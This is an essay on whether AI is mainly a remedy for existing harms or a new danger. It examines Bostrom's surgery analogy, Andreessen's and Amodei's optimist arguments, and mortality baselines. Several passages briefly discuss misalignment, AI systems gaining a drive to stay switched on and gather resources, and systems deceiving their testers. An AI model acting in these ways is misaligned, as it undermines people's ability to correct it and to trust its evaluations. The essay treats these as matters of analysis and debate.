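# Is AI mainly a remedy or a new danger? The techno-optimist case and the evidence on it

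## What the claim says, and what it is measured against

Techno-optimism is the view that technology is people's main way of solving problems, and that it does far more good than harm, or that people can make it do so. Techno-optimists point out that the world is already dangerous, since disease, ageing, poverty and war kill vast numbers of people every year. They see artificial intelligence (AI) mostly as a way out of this, so they think it is a mistake to treat its risks as a new danger added to a safe world. Critics answer that AI brings dangers of its own, including human extinction, and that existing misery does not make them smaller.

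Two analogies for the decision to build advanced AI show where the two sides disagree. *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) quotes Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote one of the field's main textbooks, as saying that governments were letting companies “essentially play Russian roulette with every human being on earth”. In this analogy, the person holding the gun is healthy and can simply put it down. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom prefers to compare building superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task, to bypass surgery for a patient with advanced heart disease. The operation could kill the patient, but without it the patient has perhaps months to live, and each day carries a small but growing chance of a fatal heart attack.

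Someone in good health would be mad to accept a one-in-ten chance of death for a prize. A dying patient might accept it gladly. Two people can therefore agree on the odds that AI ends in disaster and still disagree about building it, because they compare those odds with different baselines. The baseline is what would happen to people without the AI in question, including deaths and disasters from every other cause. In the surgery picture the heart disease is a background risk, which continues for as long as things stay as they are and so grows with waiting. The operation is a transition risk, which the patient meets once, in passing to a new condition. (Bostrom's older terms for these are state risk and step risk.)

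Which picture fits depends on who the patient is. Every living person has a fatal condition, aging, but humanity as a whole does not obviously have one, since new people are born as others die. Bostrom's argument takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now. He leaves the impersonal view, which also counts people who may exist in future, for later work. Existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, weighs much more heavily on the impersonal view, because extinction would also prevent all future people from existing. In a note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns that choosing the best timeline all things considered would require considering factors he has not covered.

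### The argument taken apart

The optimist case has five steps.

1. Existing problems are severe.
2. Technology is what solves problems of this kind.
3. AI is the strongest such technology, because it speeds up the research that produces the others.
4. Delay to AI therefore costs lives.
5. AI's own risks do not outweigh what people gain by going ahead.

Few people deny that the problems are severe, but it is less clear that technology solves them, since a vaccine saves nobody if it stays in a warehouse. Bostrom makes one of the boldest claims about AI's special strength: superintelligence could find cures for all diseases, reverse ageing, help states avoid war and counter new bioweapons. The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) makes a similar but much more modest claim, that developing countries could do in a decade what might otherwise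 take a century, provided that their governments act quickly to close gaps in power supply, connectivity, skills and institutions. This is a demanding condition, and most of what it requires is not AI.

A person can fully accept the first four steps and still reject the last. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are the clearest case. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban on advanced AI, but by Bostrom's account they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. They can agree that AI might be the best remedy ever made and still oppose building it now, because they think this attempt would almost certainly kill everyone.

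### How large the baseline is

Some 61 million people died in 2023, according to the WHO's *The top 10 causes of death* (2026), a fact sheet from the World Health Organization. That comes to about 167,000 a day, close to the 170,000 that Bostrom uses. The ten leading causes account for 54% of the total. These are the top seven, with the daily figures worked out from the yearly ones:

| Cause | Deaths in 2023 | Deaths per day |
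|---|---|---|
| Ischaemic heart disease | 9.5 million | 26,000 |
| Stroke | 6.8 million | 19,000 |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 3.6 million | 10,000 |
| Lower respiratory infections | 2.7 million | 7,400 |
| Alzheimer's disease and other dementias | 2.1 million | 5,800 |
| Diabetes | 2.0 million | 5,500 |
| Cancers of the trachea, bronchus and lung | 1.8 million | 4,900 |

Eight of the ten leading causes are chronic diseases, but in low-income countries seven of the ten are infections or conditions tied to birth and poor nutrition.

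Children make up a smaller part of the toll. An estimated 4.9 million children died before their fifth birthday in 2024, or roughly 13,000 a day, according to the WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows as 4.9 million children die* (2026). Nearly half were newborns. Deaths under five have fallen by more than half since 2000, but the decline has slowed by more than 60% since 2015.

The World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) puts the number of people living on less than $3 a day at 811 million, one in ten of the world's population, and the poverty rate has not changed since 2019. If poverty had kept falling as fast as it did between 2000 and 2013, about 243 million of these people would now be above that line. At the growth rates of the past decade, the number of people below it will be higher in 2030 than it is now.

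These figures strongly support the first step of the argument but complicate the later ones. WHO judges that most of the child deaths are preventable with proven, low-cost measures such as vaccines and skilled care at birth. Those measures are held back by a lack of money, clinics and peace, which an AI system that discovers new drugs would not supply, though one that makes village health workers more competent might help. Poverty presents a similar problem. Mahler (2026), in *Extreme Poverty*, notes that over half of the world's poor live in countries where poverty is rising, often because of conflict and weak governance. The optimist's case looks more promising for heart disease and dementia, for which medicine still lacks cures.

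The baseline also changes without AI. Around 2.3 billion people lived in extreme poverty in 1990, and broad economic growth in East and South Asia drove most of the decline since then, according to the World Bank's overview *Poverty*. Deaths from HIV and AIDS fell by 62% between 2000 and 2023. A fair comparison is between a world with AI and a world without it where such progress continues, at whatever pace, rather than with the world as it is in 2026.

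The harm from delaying AI is smaller than the daily death toll, because it includes only the deaths that AI would have prevented sooner than anything else could. If AI will one day prevent one death in ten, to take an illustrative figure, each day of delay leads to about 17,000 deaths, rather than the full daily toll of 167,000. That is still an enormous number, and it is enough to support the optimist's point that waiting has victims.

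Yearly averages also hide the part of the background risk that comes from rare, very large disasters. WHO links the COVID-19 pandemic to an estimated 22.1 million excess deaths between 2020 and 2023, almost none of which appeared in any forecast made in 2019. AI might make such disasters either rarer or more common. There are no mortality statistics for extinction.

### Three readings of “not a net-new danger”

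A net-new danger is one that raises the total risk people face, after subtracting the other risks that the same technology removes. Some notation makes this easier to handle. Let *B* be the harm people would suffer without some AI system, *s* the share of *B* that the system would remove, and *A* the harm that it would add. The system is a net-new danger if

*A* > *sB*

Optimists who deny this may be denying quite different things.

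Some of them think that *A* is close to zero because AI itself poses no real danger. They may doubt that AI will ever be powerful enough to threaten humanity, or expect powerful AI to do as its makers ask. The relevant evidence concerns how AI could cause harm, above all through misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its makers or users did not intend. Experiments and incidents in which real systems do this are direct evidence against the view. Finding no such cases would support the view less than it might seem, because the worst forecasts concern systems more capable than today's.

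Others accept that AI does harm but reply that it is old harm in a new form. Fraudsters wrote letters before they had chatbots, and would-be poisoners could already do their research in a library. The relevant measure is therefore marginal risk, the extra harm a technology makes possible beyond what existing tools allow, and only that extra harm belongs in *A*. The best evidence is a controlled comparison in which one group attempts a dangerous task with AI and another attempts it with a search engine. An old danger can still grow, however. If AI made an old crime ten times as common, nine tenths of those crimes would be new harm, because they would not have happened without it. Structural risk, which is harm that comes from how AI changes incentives, power and institutions rather than from a single accident or attacker, is harder still to classify. For example, Bove reports Russell as saying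 that the head of each leading AI company wants to “disarm” but cannot do it alone, because rivals would overtake the company and investors would remove its head. Arms races are old, but it is disputed whether this one would lead to a new kind of outcome.

Bostrom holds the remaining position, which accepts that *A* is real, new and possibly large, but maintains that *sB* is larger. In *Full speed ahead*, a critical commentary, Haggstrom stresses that Bostrom has not withdrawn his view that premature superintelligence could plausibly cause human extinction, or joined those who would welcome AI as humanity's successor. Testing Bostrom's position requires estimates of both *A* and *sB*. That means trials that show whether AI saves lives, rather than just high scores on medical exams, as well as forecasts of catastrophe and some way of comparing a steady stream of deaths with a chance of losing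 everyone at once. No trial can settle that comparison, because it is partly an ethical question.

People can easily switch between these positions in the middle of an argument, but evidence for one doesn't necessarily support another. For example, a trial in which chatbots gave amateur poisoners no useful help would be good news about marginal risk, but it would have no bearing on the risk of misalignment.

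### What counts as techno-optimism

Königs (2022), in *What is Techno-Optimism?*, describes John Danaher's 2022 article in *Philosophy & Technology* as a long-overdue systematic treatment of techno-optimism. Danaher defines the stance as the belief that “technology plays a key role in ensuring that the good prevails over the bad”. He finds strong forms of it difficult to justify, largely because nobody can foresee how technologies will develop. He defends a modest form based on human agency in using and steering technology, without assuming that progress is automatic.

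Peter Königs objects that the definition sets the wrong test. Someone who firmly believes that technology will make the world a much better place is surely a techno-optimist, whether or not she thinks that good will outweigh bad overall. The definition fits even less well when applied to a single technology. An optimist about gene editing expects it to do people good on balance, and she can expect that without having a view on whether there is more good than bad in the world. People who argue about technology want to know whether to allow it or restrict it, and Königs says that this depends on whether it makes things better or worse.

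Königs's own definition allows for uncertainty. An optimist is someone who finds the distribution of a technology's possible outcomes favourable, given the probability and value of each. He takes this to mean that we should prefer the technology's arrival to the status quo. A high chance of a large benefit with a small chance of a negligible loss is favourable. An 80% chance of a net benefit with a 20% chance of human extinction is not, and he thinks that “There is only a 20% chance of it destroying civilization” would strike us as a cynical joke. He calls a person who believes in those odds a pessimist, even though she thinks things will probably go well.

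Königs's definition suits the dispute over AI better than Danaher's, because “not a net-new danger” is a comparison with the world as it would otherwise be. His verdict on the 20% case is less secure. Bostrom concludes that, for people alive today, “even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting”. By Königs's test, this makes Bostrom an optimist about superintelligence, even at odds that Königs treats as an obvious case of pessimism. The two differ over how bad the status quo is and whose interests count. Königs puts no value on the status quo in his example, and he admits that he cannot say how small the risk of extinction must be before people should welcome superintelligent AI.

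### Where the idea comes from

The economist Julian Simon gave modern optimism its economic argument in *The Ultimate Resource* (1981). A shortage raises prices, which gives people a reason to look for new supplies and substitutes, and what they find tends to leave everyone better off than before the shortage. Simon's ultimate resource is human ingenuity, and he famously bet on it against the biologist Paul Ehrlich. By this reasoning, an AI that could do research would multiply the ingenuity that produces other resources.

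The argument about risk comes from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that forgoing a benefit is also a risk. A regulator who blocks a useful drug, for example, causes deaths that nobody traces back to the decision. Where dangers are hard to predict, Wildavsky preferred resilience, the capacity to absorb shocks and learn from them, to anticipation, the attempt to foresee and prevent each danger. He thought that societies become safer by trial and error, and that they need wealth to recover from the errors. This works as long as the errors are survivable, but trial and error cannot establish in advance whether AI's errors would be.

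His main target was the thinking that later became the precautionary principle. In the mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm when there are threats of serious or irreversible damage. Stricter versions put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the new activity. Max More, a philosopher of the transhumanist movement, responded in the 2000s with the proactionary principle. Under this principle, the freedom to innovate is valuable in itself, and anyone who proposes a restriction should weigh its downsides too, including the opportunities it closes off. Much of the dispute over AI is about whether the burden of proof falls on developers to show that a system is safe or on critics to show that it is dangerous.

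The physicist David Deutsch took the idea furthest in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argued that problems are inevitable but soluble, because anything the laws of physics permit can be achieved with the right knowledge. If he is right, making AI safe is a soluble problem too. But he does not guarantee that people will solve any given problem in time, and the two sides of the AI debate disagree about timing.

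### Who holds what

Reid Hoffman, who co-founded LinkedIn and the AI company Inflection, sorts opinion on AI into four camps, according to the Wharton business school's publication Knowledge at Wharton. Doomers want to stop AI because they see it as an existential threat. Gloomers think job losses are inevitable. Zoomers want to move ahead at full speed, and bloomers, including Hoffman, want to move ahead with some caution. Hoffman invests in the industry and makes his own camp the most attractive, but the categories are useful enough.

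Hoffman's zoomers are better known as accelerationists, who think AI development should go as fast as possible. Their online movement is called effective accelerationism, or e/acc, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen is the best-known author on that side. Their most serious argument is Wildavsky's, that delay also has victims, who don't appear on television.

Moderate optimists share the hope but attach conditions. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) calls AI “a rare path to greater prosperity” at a time when development is at its slowest pace in 75 years, but warns that importing AI tools is not enough.

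Hoffman's scheme has no place for people who see AI as important but fairly ordinary. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out this position in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly even when AI research moves fast. On their view, extinction and a cure for ageing by 2040 both look less likely, which shrinks both sides of the inequality above.

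Among those who want a slowdown, Yudkowsky and Soares propose that states ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure for it and research into better algorithms. Russell criticises governments that let private companies run the AI race without effective regulation, and the research centre he founded at Berkeley works towards AI that is “provably beneficial”. Neither position requires hostility to technology in general.

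Bostrom fits none of these camps neatly. For many parameter settings in his models, he recommends moving quickly until the capability exists, then pausing briefly before full deployment, a policy he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". An accelerationist would like the speed, and a cautious regulator would like the pause. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

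## The optimists' case in their own arguments

In June 2023 Marc Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World* on the website of a16z, the venture capital firm he co-founded. Hundreds of scientists and executives had just signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Andreessen answers five fears: that AI will kill everyone, ruin society with harmful output, take all the jobs, cause crippling inequality, and help bad people do bad things. He says the first four are not real. He accepts the fifth and adds another danger, that China might come to dominate AI.

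He therefore mixes all three readings of "not a net-new danger". He holds that *A*, the harm AI adds, is zero for extinction. He says crime is an old danger with a new tool. He also expects AI used for defence to make the world "much safer" than it is today, so in effect he is saying that the benefits exceed the harm.

### More intelligence, better outcomes

Andreessen starts from a social science finding that smarter people tend to do better at almost everything, including school, income, health, parenting and resolving conflicts. He also credits intelligence with raising living standards some 10,000-fold over 4,000 years. He gives no source for this figure, which is far above the usual estimates of growth in income per person. Because AI can add to human intelligence, he expects it to improve all these outcomes further.

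Part of this argument is sound. If better tools help researchers find cures, AI used as a better tool should help them find more. But other advantages of intelligence are relative. A clever applicant gets the job because the other applicants are less clever, and if they all use the same AI system, there is still only one job.

The bigger problem is that in these studies the intelligence belongs to the person who benefits from it. If a machine were more intelligent than any human and its aims differed from ours, Andreessen's evidence would be a reason to expect its aims to prevail over ours. People who fear superintelligence do so because they agree with him that intelligence is powerful. Matthew Yglesias, a journalist who shares much of the optimists' faith in technology, makes a similar point in his newsletter Slow Boring by imagining that advanced aliens will land tomorrow. He writes that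 people would be a little excited but also pretty scared, since the invention of ocean-going ships was not good news for the peoples of the Americas.

### Can something that is not alive pursue a goal?

A category error is the mistake of giving a thing a property that things of its kind cannot have, as when someone asks what the number seven weighs. Andreessen says that people make this mistake when they worry that AI will decide to kill humanity. AI is mathematics and code, and evolution never primed it to fight for survival. In his words, "it doesn't have goals, it doesn't want to kill you, because it's not alive". The argument has four steps:

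1. Only living things have goals.
2. AI is not alive.
3. So AI has no goals.
4. A thing without goals will not set out to kill anyone.

Whether the first step is true depends on what "goal" means. If a goal is a felt desire, current machines may well have none, though philosophers disagree about this. To engineers, a system has a goal if it picks its actions by their effect on some outcome, and picks different actions when circumstances change. A homing missile has a goal in this sense because it turns when the aircraft turns, and it is just as dangerous to the pilot even though it isn't alive and wants nothing. Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow defined purpose in machines along these lines in "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" in 1943, the same year as the first paper on neural networks, which Andreessen mentions in his closing lines.

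The argument only seems to work because "goal" changes its meaning halfway through. The first step is false if "goal" is meant in the engineer's sense, and if it means a felt desire, the conclusion is no longer reassuring, because a missile can pursue and kill without feeling anything. *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a reply from Point Nine, another venture capital firm, criticizes Andreessen for focusing on his critics' psychology and saying almost nothing about the issue itself.

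A better argument is that evolution gave animals a drive to survive and dominate, but AI developers do not deliberately train that drive into their systems, so perhaps we should not expect them to have it. Critics answer that a system will do better at almost any long-term task if it stays switched on and gathers resources, so the drive could appear without anybody intending it. One commenter under Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Dial of Progress* disputes this, saying that the strongest agents trained by trial and error do not learn such intermediate goals. This objection is useful because experiments can test it, though it concerned the systems that existed at the time.

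The optimists' case also depends on AI pursuing goals. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote the most detailed optimist forecast, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He defines powerful AI partly as a system that can be given tasks lasting days or weeks and "goes off and does those tasks autonomously". A system that cures cancer will have to keep working toward the cure when its first attempts fail. If AI could not pursue outcomes at all, much of the optimists' medical forecast would fail along with the argument that AI could cause extinction.

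Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who teaches and invests in AI, reached Andreessen's conclusion more tentatively in *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!* (2023). He says he struggles to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction, while he can already see it improving healthcare and education and making cars safer. He lists bias, inaccurate output, job losses and concentrated power as real problems. He also reports an argument popular among AI's critics on the left, that talk of doom distracts regulators from harms that exist now. Ng doesn't claim to have ruled out extinction. His failure to see how AI could cause it is weak evidence that it couldn't, especially when scientists he "really respect[s]", such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, think they do see how. Ng acknowledges this and promises to talk to people who might explain it to him.

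### What would count against the fear?

Andreessen also objects that the fear is unscientific. He asks what the testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. He says believers mostly answer, "You can't prove it won't happen!"

These are good questions. Someone who takes an AI system's bad behaviour in tests as proof of danger, and its good behaviour as proof that it is hiding something, has a view that no result could count against. Probability theory does not allow this. Let *H* be the hypothesis that advanced AI will be dangerously misaligned, and *E* the observation that today's systems deceive their testers. Then

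*P*(*H*) = *P*(*H* | *E*) *P*(*E*) + *P*(*H* | not *E*) *P*(not *E*)

A person's present confidence in *H* is a weighted average of what it would be after each possible result, so if finding deception would raise it, finding none must lower it. Suppose someone gives *H* a probability of 20%, and thinks tests are 80% likely to find deception if *H* is true and 30% likely if it is false. Finding deception should raise her confidence to 40%, and a clean result should lower it to about 7%. A worried person can therefore answer Andreessen by naming such tests in advance.

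The same demand applies to his own claim that "AI will not destroy the world", which is also a forecast that no observation made in 2023 could have refuted. Physicists on the Manhattan Project asked whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and they did the calculation before the first test, using a theory of how fast the heat would escape. AI researchers have no comparable theory of what large trained systems will do, so the fear is hard to confirm or dismiss.

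Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI, renewed the objection in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). They complain that the AI safety community has no standard argument and no single text that critics could answer. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that they accept only empirical evidence. The commenter is right that an argument can be good before anyone has tested its conclusion. But a long argument gets weaker with each uncertain step, so it matters a great deal which steps people have tested.

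### If machines do the work

The lump-of-labour fallacy is the belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so a machine that does some of it leaves less for people. Andreessen says this is wrong because machines lower the cost of making things, so prices fall and customers spend what they save on other things, which creates new jobs. Workers who use the new technology also produce more per hour, and employers compete for them by raising wages. He thinks that if AI replaced *all* existing labour, prices would fall to nearly zero and entrepreneurs would rush to hire people and AI for new industries.

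*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, October 2023) also uses the economist David Ricardo's idea of comparative advantage. Even someone who is best at everything gains by buying some things from others, because her time is limited. Andreessen concludes that free markets guarantee high employment whatever the level of technology.

The theory is much less informative about pay. Imagine an AI system that can write 100 reports or draft 200 plans in an hour, while a person can write 1 report or draft 4 plans. The person is worse at both, but her disadvantage is smaller for plans, so it makes sense for her to draft plans while the AI writes reports. But if an hour of the AI system's time costs $1, it can draft 4 plans for 2 cents, so nobody will pay her more than that for an hour's work, and she cannot live on it. Horses presumably had a comparative advantage over tractors at some task too,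 but farmers stopped keeping most of them. The wage example assumes that people can build more AI capacity at the same price. If computing power stays scarce, her wage could be much higher.

Economists can worry about AI without believing that the amount of work is fixed. It is enough to think that AI will replace human skills more often than it makes them more valuable, which is uncertain. Ng, who accepts most of the optimist case, says he is more worried about job losses than Andreessen is.

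On inequality, Andreessen argues that the owner of a technology gets richest by selling it to everyone, as carmakers and phone companies did. He cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create. This is a reasonable argument that AI services will be cheap, but cheap AI does not give people who have lost their wages an income to pay for food and rent.

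### The dangers Andreessen accepts

Andreessen says there is "no question" that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments. He thinks a ban would be hopeless because AI is mathematics and code that anyone can learn from free courses, and enforcing one would take a world government that monitored every computer. He proposes relying on existing laws, which already prohibit nearly everything a criminal might do with AI, and giving defenders the same tools as attackers.

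Existing law is a good answer to fraud, where there are many small offences and the police can learn from each case, but an engineered pandemic could kill millions before anyone was prosecuted. Defences are also stronger against some threats than others. A software company can send a repair to millions of machines in a day, but a vaccine takes months to test and manufacture. Andreessen doesn't estimate whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI. He also exaggerates how easy AI is to obtain. The ideas are mostly free, but the strongest systems need huge numbers of specialised chips, whose export to China the United States already restricts.

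Andreessen considers China the greatest risk. He believes that its government sees AI as a means of controlling its population and intends to export that system, so he thinks the West must win the AI race. He has a similar worry about control at home. He writes that AI will probably become "the control layer for everything in the world", and he fears that a small group of activists and officials will decide what it may output. These are large dangers, and AI creates most of them, but Andreessen denies that slowing its development would help.

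His closing plan is hard to reconcile with this. According to The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?*, he wants large firms and start-ups to build as fast as they can, open-source AI to spread without barriers, and the West to achieve global dominance. But spreading open-source AI could undercut Western dominance, because Chinese engineers can download it too.

### A century of biology in a decade

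Amodei's forecast is far more careful. He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He then borrows a question from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and if it runs short of planes, more pilots won't help. So how much does extra intelligence help with a given task, and what else runs short? He lists five things that intelligence alone cannot speed up, at least at first:

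| Limit | Amodei's examples |
|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for earlier ones |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have many theories and too little accelerator data to choose between them |
| Intrinsic complexity | Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead |
| Constraints from humans | Trial regulations, habits, and the behaviour of governments |
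| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light, and computation needs a minimum of energy |

Biology faces several of these limits, but Amodei thinks that a small number of discoveries drive most of its progress, perhaps one major one a year. They tend to be tools, such as CRISPR gene editing or new kinds of microscope. The same few scientists often make several of them, which suggests to him that skill is scarce. Many could also have come earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes in general. He guesses that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as frequent, and so fit the next 50 to 100 years of biology into 5 to 10. This might prevent nearly all infectious disease, cut cancer by 95% or more, and extend the human lifespan to 150 years.

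He expects clinical trials to slow this less than people think. Trials are large and slow partly because most new drugs barely work. Regulators approve a drug with big, obvious effects much faster, as they did when they approved COVID vaccines in nine months.

The CRISPR example relies on hindsight. Biologists in 1990 knew of thousands of curiosities besides this bacterial one, and most led nowhere. A cleverer researcher might have spotted the right one sooner, or might have had to test a great many of them, and testing is the slow part. Ageing is a harder case, since a trial of a drug that lengthens life could take decades. Amodei recognises this and hopes for reliable biological markers of ageing that would give an answer sooner, but researchers would first have to find them.

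In a LessWrong discussion of the essay, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, one commenter objects that Amodei is too cautious because he seems to assume AI will stay slightly above the best humans for 5 to 10 years instead of far surpassing them. Amodei argues in a footnote that AI will probably help build better AI, but with a smaller effect than people imagine, because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. If the commenter is right, both cures and systems that nobody can control could arrive sooner.

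Amodei also claims less for AI on problems further from the laboratory. He is less confident that it can fix poverty, where corruption and weak institutions stand in the way, and he sees "no strong reason" to expect it to favour democracy and peace, since it can help either side in a conflict. He is perhaps too hopeful even about medicine. He says people generally get a drug once companies have developed it, yet many children still die for lack of vaccines that already exist.

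Amodei also describes only what happens "if everything goes right". In the notation used earlier, he is estimating *sB* on the assumption that *A* is small. He thinks market forces make many of the benefits close to inevitable, while people can still change the risks a great deal, so he puts most of his effort into the risks. Andreessen has similar hopes but wants everyone to worry less. By September 2026, Amodei was calling for the industry to pace its progress, in an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier".

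### Is delay a form of murder?

The manifesto's most forceful claim is the moral one that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". Andreessen calls the deaths that the missing AI would have prevented "a form of murder", and he means deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war as well as from disease.

A delay to AI causes a particular person's death only if the AI would have led to a remedy for what killed her, and the remedy would have reached her in time, through trials, factories and a health service she could afford. The delay must also have held up the remedy, which it did not if the trials were going to take just as long anyway. It must also be true that nothing else would have saved her, and that the faster AI would not have killed her in some other way.

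Even under these conditions, delaying AI could lead to many deaths. Dementia kills 5,800 people a day. Suppose there is a 50% chance that advanced AI leads to a treatment that prevents half of these deaths, and that each day of delay to the AI delays the treatment by half a day. Then a day's delay leads to 5,800 × ½ × ½ × ½, or about 725, additional expected deaths, and a year's delay leads to about 265,000. These inputs are invented, but a number this large should be taken seriously.

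The same year of delay might also let researchers make AI safer. With about 8.3 billion people alive, the delay would save more lives than it loses if it lowered the chance that AI kills everyone by more than about 1 in 31,000. If it did nothing for safety, it would cause deaths without preventing any. Counting other diseases would raise the threshold, perhaps by a lot. Andreessen's claim that every delay causes more deaths than it prevents depends on his assumption that AI will not kill people on that scale.

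The word "any" is also too strong. A rule about chatbots for children does not delay a cancer drug, and a pause on the largest general systems would let medical researchers keep using their specialised tools. If Amodei is right that the big gains need an AI that does everything a biologist does, a pause on general systems would do more harm. Andreessen's later views weaken his claim. In a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), the summary of a podcast interview, he says that both utopians and doomers expect change too soon, because the world is messy and has eight billion people in it. If change will be slow, a short delay to AI would cause fewer deaths in the near term.

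Calling a delay to AI "murder" equates failing to save people with killing them, and many philosophers think killing is worse. Philippa Foot argued in 1967 that the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to help them. James Rachels disagreed in 1975, using the example of a man who means to drown his young cousin, finds the boy already drowning in the bath, and happily watches him die. Rachels thought this man was as bad as one who holds the child under. But murder requires intent, and while both of Rachels's men want the child dead, a regulator who delays AI wants to prevent deaths.

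Andreessen could reply that a regulator stops others from saving lives, which is worse than failing to save them herself, just as holding back a lifeguard is worse than staying on the beach. This is the best version of his argument, and it is a serious objection to careless regulation. But people may reasonably stop a rescue that puts strangers at risk without their consent, for example if the lifeguard's boat might run over other swimmers. The two sides disagree about whether AI puts people at risk in this way.

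If failing to prevent a preventable death were murder, many people would also be guilty of it, including every investor who funded a photo-sharing app when the money could have bought vaccines. Wildavsky's more modest claim about the victims of delay does not have this problem.

### Optimists who disagree

Yglesias describes a "Techno-Optimist's Fallacy", which goes from the true claim that technology has done people enormous good to the false one that every technology does. He had been trying for months to write about it, but kept giving up because he doubted that anyone really committed it, until the manifesto appeared. Fentanyl makers, for example, have become much more productive over the past decade, and he doubts that optimists in San Francisco are pleased. He agrees with Andreessen that activists were wrong to strangle nuclear power in the 1970s, but says it doesn't follow that shops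 should sell tactical warheads or that there should be no nuclear regulation.

Mowshowitz objects to the same way of thinking in *The Dial of Progress*, where he denies that progress is a single dial that society can only turn up or down. A person can want more housing, more nuclear power and faster drug approval, and still want one technology developed more slowly. This is difficult to argue to Andreessen, because his list of enemies includes "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "risk management" alongside "de-growth".

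The best defence comes from a reader of Yglesias, who says techno-optimists believe that activists and officials are bad at judging which technology to allow, not that all technology is good. Governments have certainly blocked useful things, so this argument deserves an answer. But it is about who should decide, and someone could accept it and still think that AI is extremely dangerous.

### Baptists, bootleggers and investors

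Andreessen suspects his opponents' motives and explains them with an economists' story about Prohibition. Baptists wanted to ban alcohol because they thought it wicked, and bootleggers supported the ban because it made them rich. In AI, he says, the Baptists sincerely fear catastrophe, while the bootleggers are companies that want rules too expensive for smaller rivals to follow. He thinks the bootleggers usually win, and his example is the Dodd-Frank Act. Congress passed it after the 2008 financial crisis to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", but it left those banks bigger than before. He also calls AI risk a cult and says that researchers whose salaries depend on AI danger are probably bootleggers too.

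Regulatory capture is a real problem, and when lawmakers write AI rules, they should check whether a proposed licence would keep out everyone except the firms that asked for it. But the fact that some firms would profit from regulation doesn't show that AI is safe, just as bootleggers' profits from Prohibition didn't show that alcohol was harmless.

The same suspicion applies to Andreessen. He ends the June essay by saying his firm is "thrilled to back" as many AI engineers as it can, and 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation "Is a Form of Murder"* points out that venture capitalists gain most when nobody else has a say over AI. Amodei runs a company that sells AI, and he writes that he had avoided praising the technology's benefits partly because he did not want to sound like a propagandist or spend too much time "talking your book", an investor's phrase for promoting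 what one already owns.

These interests are a reason to check the optimists' claims, but they don't prove the claims false. Someone who sincerely believed that AI would save the world would also invest in it, so we can't infer from Andreessen's investments whether he is sincere or cynical. His category-error argument fails because of a flaw that readers can find in the text, and it would fail whoever had written it. Motive matters more when readers have to take an author's word for something, such as when the head of an AI company predicts what AI will soon be able to do.

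### The case in government

Andreessen wrote the June essay with Washington in mind. He told the technology writer Ben Thompson that a "hysterical freakout" had reached the capital (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*). Within two years, parts of the essay's argument had become American policy.

At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told other governments he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He said the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety" and warned that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also made the bootlegger argument, that when a large incumbent asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. He promised that AI would make workers more productive and would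 not replace them. The United States then declined to sign the summit's declaration.

President Donald Trump was still making the optimists' case in September 2026, after several AI companies had paused work over safety problems that summer. He vowed not to hold the technology back, according to the Associated Press report *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). On 29 September he signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, in which the companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it, according to NDTV Profit's report of the signing. On 4 October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported that month.

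The administration has adopted Andreessen's views on regulation and on the race with China more fully than his view that the danger is imaginary. It has asked for auditors, which it would have little reason to do if it thought AI was harmless.

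## Arguments that AI brings dangers of its own

Cars and coal have killed many millions of people, but few would call either a threat to humanity. There were always survivors, who demanded seat belts and cleaner air. Wildavsky's trial and error works on dangers of this kind. Critics of the optimist case think AI could cause a disaster that leaves no survivors to correct the mistake.

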